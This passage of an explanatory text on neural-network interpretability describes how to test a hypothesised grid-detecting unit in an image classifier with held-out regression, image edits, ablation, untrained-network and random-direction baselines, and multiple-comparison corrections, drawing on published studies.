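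For colour, the researcher can use the same kind of program that named the colours in Broden. The next step is to divide the unit's activation range into ten levels and sample 200 patches from each, including the lowest, as in the studies of curve detectors. Half of the patches serve to fit a formula that predicts activation from the measurements. The other half test it:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

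A perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

| Information used for the prediction | *R*² on held-out patches |
|---|---|
| Colour names | 0.06 |
| ImageNet category of the photograph | 0.22 |
| Grid score | 0.41 |
| Grid score and colour names | 0.43 |
| Grid score and category | 0.47 |

The grid score predicts activation much better than colour does, and adding colour to it improves the prediction only slightly. The category also partly predicts activation, because fences and crosswords contain grids. But adding the grid score to the category more than doubles the *R*², so the unit is not simply a fence detector.

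More than half of the variance is unexplained. Some of it may come from the score's mistakes, such as those on rows of dots, and some from other things that activate the unit. Looking at patches with a low grid score and a high activation would help distinguish these causes. Strong activations are also far more common in this sample than in ordinary photographs, so the researcher should weight each activation level by its true frequency before describing the unit's typical behaviour.

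### Editing the photographs

A correlation with the grid score doesn't show that the grid causes the activation. The researcher therefore edits 100 photographs of grids that activate the unit strongly. The table shows how much activation remains after the edits.

| Edit | Activation, with the original as 100% |
|---|---|
| Fill the gridded surface with its average colour | 12% |
| Keep the gridded surface and make the rest grey | 83% |
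| Change the grid's hue but not its brightness | 95% |
| Scramble the phase of the gridded surface | 35% |
| Smooth an equally large area elsewhere | 94% |

The first edit shows that the grid is necessary for the unit's response in these photographs, and the second shows that it is almost sufficient. DuTell and colleagues ran the same two tests on their texture measurements by generating textures without one family of measurements or with only one family. No single family was enough, but because the families overlap, most could be left out with little visible loss, including one with 15,336 measurements. So when removing something has little effect, it may be because something else carries the same information.

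Phase scrambling, which Ge and colleagues used to make their colour images, tests a finer distinction. It breaks a picture into waves and shifts each wave by a random amount without changing its strength. If the shifts are the same in all three colour channels, it also preserves the relations between the channels.

If whatever leaves one side of a picture re-enters on the other, the correlation between the picture and a shifted copy depends only on the strengths of the waves. A scrambled grid therefore repeats as regularly as before, but it loses its sharp lines, which exist only where the crests of many waves coincide. The unit's activation falls to 35% of its original level, so repetition alone is not enough for a strong response. Crossings at random positions also produced only a weak response in the drawings. "Regularly repeating crossed lines" would therefore be a more accurate name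 than "grid-like texture".

Ge and colleagues state that phase scrambling preserves the distribution of pixel colours. It does preserve the average and variance of each channel, but not the full distribution. A black and white grid turns into many shades of grey, so part of the fall to 35% could come from the loss of pure black and white. Applying the same shades to an unscrambled grid would test this.

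### Removing the unit

None of these tests shows whether the classifier uses the unit. To find out, the researcher ablates it, which means setting its activation to zero at every position. For a feature that is a direction *d* of length 1, the equivalent is to subtract the part of the layer's activations *a* that lies along it:

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *d*)*d*

Overall accuracy falls only from 76.1% to 76.0%, but accuracy in the three categories named in advance falls by 18 points for chain-link fences, 12 for window screens and 8 for crosswords.

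*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports this pattern in real networks. One unit in an AlexNet trained on scenes responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one category.

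Naming the categories in advance matters because, among many categories, accuracy on at least one can fall sharply by chance. Suppose an ablation changes 5% of answers, from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right. With ImageNet's 50 validation photographs per category, the change in a category's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 3 points. Among 1,000 categories, the largest fall would be around 10 points, even if the unit had nothing to do with any of them. For the scene network, with 200 photographs in each of 365 categories, the largest fall would be about 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the results on beds. Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions in the same layer, which reduced accuracy on individual categories less than ablating units did.

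A small fall would have been harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that ablation can fail to change a network's behaviour because other pathways compensate. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that several units contribute to recognising each category. Removing the five most important units for a category lowered accuracy on that category by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly silences units during training, were less sensitive to the loss of any single unit.

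### Untrained networks, random directions and the cost of searching

A researcher who searches 512 units for a good example may find one by luck. If each unit had a 5% chance of passing a test by accident, about 26 would pass. In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. The usual analysis found places in the brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

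An untrained network with random weights is a useful comparison because it can respond to simple properties without having learned anything. Hermann and Lampinen decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and decoded shape and texture better than chance.

An earlier study showed 336 pictures of dots and other shapes to a network trained on ImageNet, and concluded that 9.6% of the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer responded to the number of objects. Zhang and Wu (2020) challenged this conclusion in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*. Using the same pictures, they found that the share was 12.8% in an untrained network. In the trained network, the share fell to about 2% when they used 20 pictures per condition instead of seven, and to zero with 80.

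The fall to zero is weaker evidence than it looks. A unit counted as a number unit only if number had a significant effect on its response and the style of the pictures did not. With more pictures, even tiny effects of style become significant, so more units fail. About 60% of units still met the requirement in a network that Zhang and Wu had trained to count, so it can be met. Dividing the variance avoids much of this difficulty because it measures how large an effect is. The result for the untrained network doesn't depend on this argument.

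For the grid unit, the researcher makes 99 untrained copies of the network and shows them the 216 drawings. Each unit's score is its pattern share if it responds most to grids, and zero otherwise. The researcher keeps the highest score from the matching layer of each copy and applies the formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*:

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real unit) / (number of copies + 1)

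If three copies reach 62%, *p* is 4/100, or 0.04. This comparison already accounts for the search through 512 units, because every copy also had 512 chances to produce a good unit. The alternative is to test the unit against randomly chosen untrained units and divide the 5% threshold by 512. That would require at least 10,239 random draws, because the smallest possible *p* is 1 divided by one more than the number of draws.

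The correction can change the conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a test of whether the layers of BERT, a language model, contain information about the sentiment of film reviews. Classifiers trained on each layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 randomized copies of BERT.

Comparing the unit with random directions in the trained layer is a separate test of whether the unit is special within its layer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that the top images of random directions looked as meaningful as those of single units. *Network Dissection* later found that random rotations made units match human labels less well. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation test and found the same in an ordinary ResNet-50. But rotation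 did not reduce the match in a ResNet-50 with the activation function removed at the tested layer, or in ConvNeXt. In such layers, a single unit may be no better a candidate for a feature than any other direction.

The researcher therefore rotates the layer at random 99 times and again keeps the best of the 512 directions each time. If none reaches 62%, *p* is 0.01.

### Where the tests can still mislead

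The 62% for our unit describes the 216 drawings and may not hold for photographs. Aubry and Russell compared computer-generated objects with photographs of real ones on a turntable. For the generated objects, the share of variance due to differences between individual objects rose from 28.2% after AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer to 49.4% in the last hidden layer. For the photographs, it rose only from 21.6% to 30.5%. The two experiments varied the view in different ways, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the direction of an effect carries over more reliably than its size.

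The drawings also leave some properties untested. If all the grids have lines 12 pixels apart, a unit that does not respond to grids with wider spacing will still pass every test on the drawings.

Testing a method on a system with known properties helps, but doesn't guarantee that it works on a real network. Dey and colleagues built 28 artificial filters that varied in stripe width, angle and phase, then tried four statistical methods for recovering these properties. One method found all three, another missed the angle, and the other two found none. They then applied the two better methods to the first two layers of InceptionV1. They had no numerical score for these results, so they judged by eye whether pictures made from the results matched the properties they expected from earlier work.
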